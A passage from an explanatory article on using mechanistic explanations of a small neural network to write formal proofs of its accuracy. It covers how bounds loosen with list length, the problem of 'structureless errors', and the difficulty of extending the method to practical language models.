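at least 60% attention:   0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2    nothing proved
```

The proof then covers only lists in which no digit is exactly one below the largest. These make up 6,562 of the 10,000 possible lists, so the proof can establish only that accuracy is at least 65.6%, even if the network is always right. For lists of 20 digits, checking every list would take 10²⁰ runs, while the proof would still need 100 comparisons. But the proved accuracy would fall to about 12%, even with the same attention figures.

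Gross and colleagues compared proofs that used different amounts of understanding of a model and found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. They also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so the method is a useful test of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A poor explanation weakens the bound or lengthens the proof, but it does not produce a false theorem.

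The main obstacle was *structureless errors*, Gross and colleagues' term for small effects in the weights that an explanation doesn't account for. Suppose there are 100 of these effects, and each can move the answer's score by 0.1 in either direction. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 10. These allowances accumulate through the calculation and can make the final bound useless. The team also failed to shorten much of the part of the proof that covers what the network copies to its output.

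*Evaluating Explanations* cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025, but no one appears to have produced a useful proof of this kind for a language model of practical size. Such a proof would also need a definition of a correct answer, which is easy to write for "output the largest number" but does not exist for "be harmless". Gross and colleagues suggest that larger networks may require estimates of how errors typically combine. The resulting figures would probably be tighter, but they would no longer be worst-case guarantees.
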